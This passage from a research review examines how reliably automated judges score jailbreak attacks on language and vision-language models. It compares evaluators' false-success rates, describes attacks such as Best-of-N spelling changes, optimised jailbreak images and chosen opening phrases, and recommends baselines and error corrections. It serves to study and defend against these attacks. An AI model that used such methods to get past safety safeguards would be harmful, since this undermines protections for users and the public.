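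A lenient judge can also understate an improvement. When the attack could rewrite the whole prompt, selected openings raised the success rate on Llama-3 by 65 points under Zhu and colleagues' own judge. Under JailbreakBench's judge, the rate rose from 38.0% to 82.2%, about two thirds as much, because that judge counted many of the standard opening's empty replies as successes. The selected openings still had higher success rates under all four judges on all four models, so the ranking in this case doesn't depend on the judge.

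### How reliable are newer judges?

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about this. Mu tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies to text attacks, using the same language model for the five that need one. The first set has 400 replies, including refusals, and the second has 330, excluding refusals.

JADES was the best evaluator on both sets. It splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. The same researchers built JADES and the first set, which could have favoured JADES, but they did not build the second.

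When most attacks fail, a judge can agree closely with the labels and still count many false successes. On the second set, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it counted 30 failures as successes and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. These errors partly cancel, so the judge would have reported an overall success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%. Another attack could produce a different mix of errors that might not cancel.

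*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from tests of five text attacks on four open models. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned evaluator had scored above 0.5, and people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also reports fewer replies at each step up the five-point harm scale, which rules out a harmful majority of 78%.) A reply counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even partially or with false information, so strict labelling doesn't explain the low rate.

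They then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges were right only slightly more than half the time. HarmBench's judge had agreed with 88.3% of the labels in Mu's first set, but here it was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma 3 model.

The two results are compatible because the samples differ. In the second study, one judge had already flagged every reply, rightly or wrongly, and judges seem to make the same mistakes. For some requests, all four judges agreed almost every time and were still mostly wrong. The "coin flip" result therefore applies only to replies that another judge has flagged.

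Those replies matter when an attack searches for a high score. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, sends a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to the spelling and keeps the reply that the judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

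The same problem affects some of the evidence on sampling. Beyer and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 50 replies to a request scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT, and two of the models they tested also appear in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Their comparison between objectives may still hold, since the same judge scored both, but the success rates are probably too high.

Collecting more flagged replies for each request raises confidence that the attack worked. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being really harmful, and the errors are independent, that confidence is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. In practice a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same request, so the true confidence with several replies would be lower.

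None of these studies labelled replies to jailbreak images. The nearest evidence from VLM research is Chen and colleagues' test of mismatched requests and replies, which Llama Guard 3 failed badly.

### What a paper should report

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates to results from medical trials. A new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Attack success rates can mislead in the same way if one study allows one attempt per request and another allows ten, or if their judges define success differently.

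A paper on jailbreak images first needs a baseline without the jailbreak image, using the same requests, judge, sampling settings and any text that the attack adds. The added text matters because UltraBreak's text instruction alone was enough to jailbreak LLaVA-1.6. A second baseline should replace the jailbreak image with random noise of the same strength or, better, with a shuffled copy of the optimised changes, as in *DIVA*. The difference in success rate between the attack and this second baseline is what the objective contributed.

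Several judges are better than one, as long as they don't all reward the same feature. A study that optimizes images for hateful text needs a judge that ignores tone, and a study that optimizes for an opening that agrees to the request needs one that scores the whole reply. Because judges can agree and still be wrong, the paper should also report how many replies were refusals, incomplete, off topic or useful, so that readers can apply their own standard.

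People should check a random sample of replies for each objective, including some that the judge rejected, and they should see the request but not which image produced the reply. The sample gives estimates of $t$ and $f$, which allow a correction:

$$s = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} - f}{t - f}$$

If a judge labels 40% of all attempts as successful, including 95% of real successes and 30% of failures ($f$), the corrected success rate is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 15%. The judge's error rates must be estimated separately for each objective, because applying the same correction to all of them would leave their ranking unchanged. These corrections are imprecise when samples are small. With 100 labelled failures and an $f$ of 30%, the margin of error on $f$ alone is about nine percentage points.

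Models choose their words partly at random, so one reply per request isn't enough to measure an image's success rate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* argues against giving an image a single yes-or-no label for this reason. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) separates a jailbreak's strength, or how far it disables the model's safeguards, from its success, the highest judge score among several replies. The two can differ widely. If one image always works on half the requests and never on the rest, while another works half the time on every request, both succeed on 50% of single replies. When one success in ten replies is enough, the first image stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.9%.

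Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish between using one judge to pick the best of several replies and another to score it, and using the same judge for both. When the same judge does both, any reply it wrongly picks as a successful jailbreak is also scored as one. A paper should therefore report the success rate for single replies, the rate at which at least one of a stated number of replies succeeds, and the judge used at each step. It should also repeat the optimisation from several starting images, since sampling more replies to one image can't show how much the results vary between images.

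The test requests should cover subjects that the targets didn't. A random split of AdvBench doesn't ensure this. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of its 520 requests ask for instructions to make a bomb. Some of these will almost certainly end up in the training set and others in the test set. Researchers can avoid the problem by removing whole subjects from the training set and reporting the results for each subject separately.
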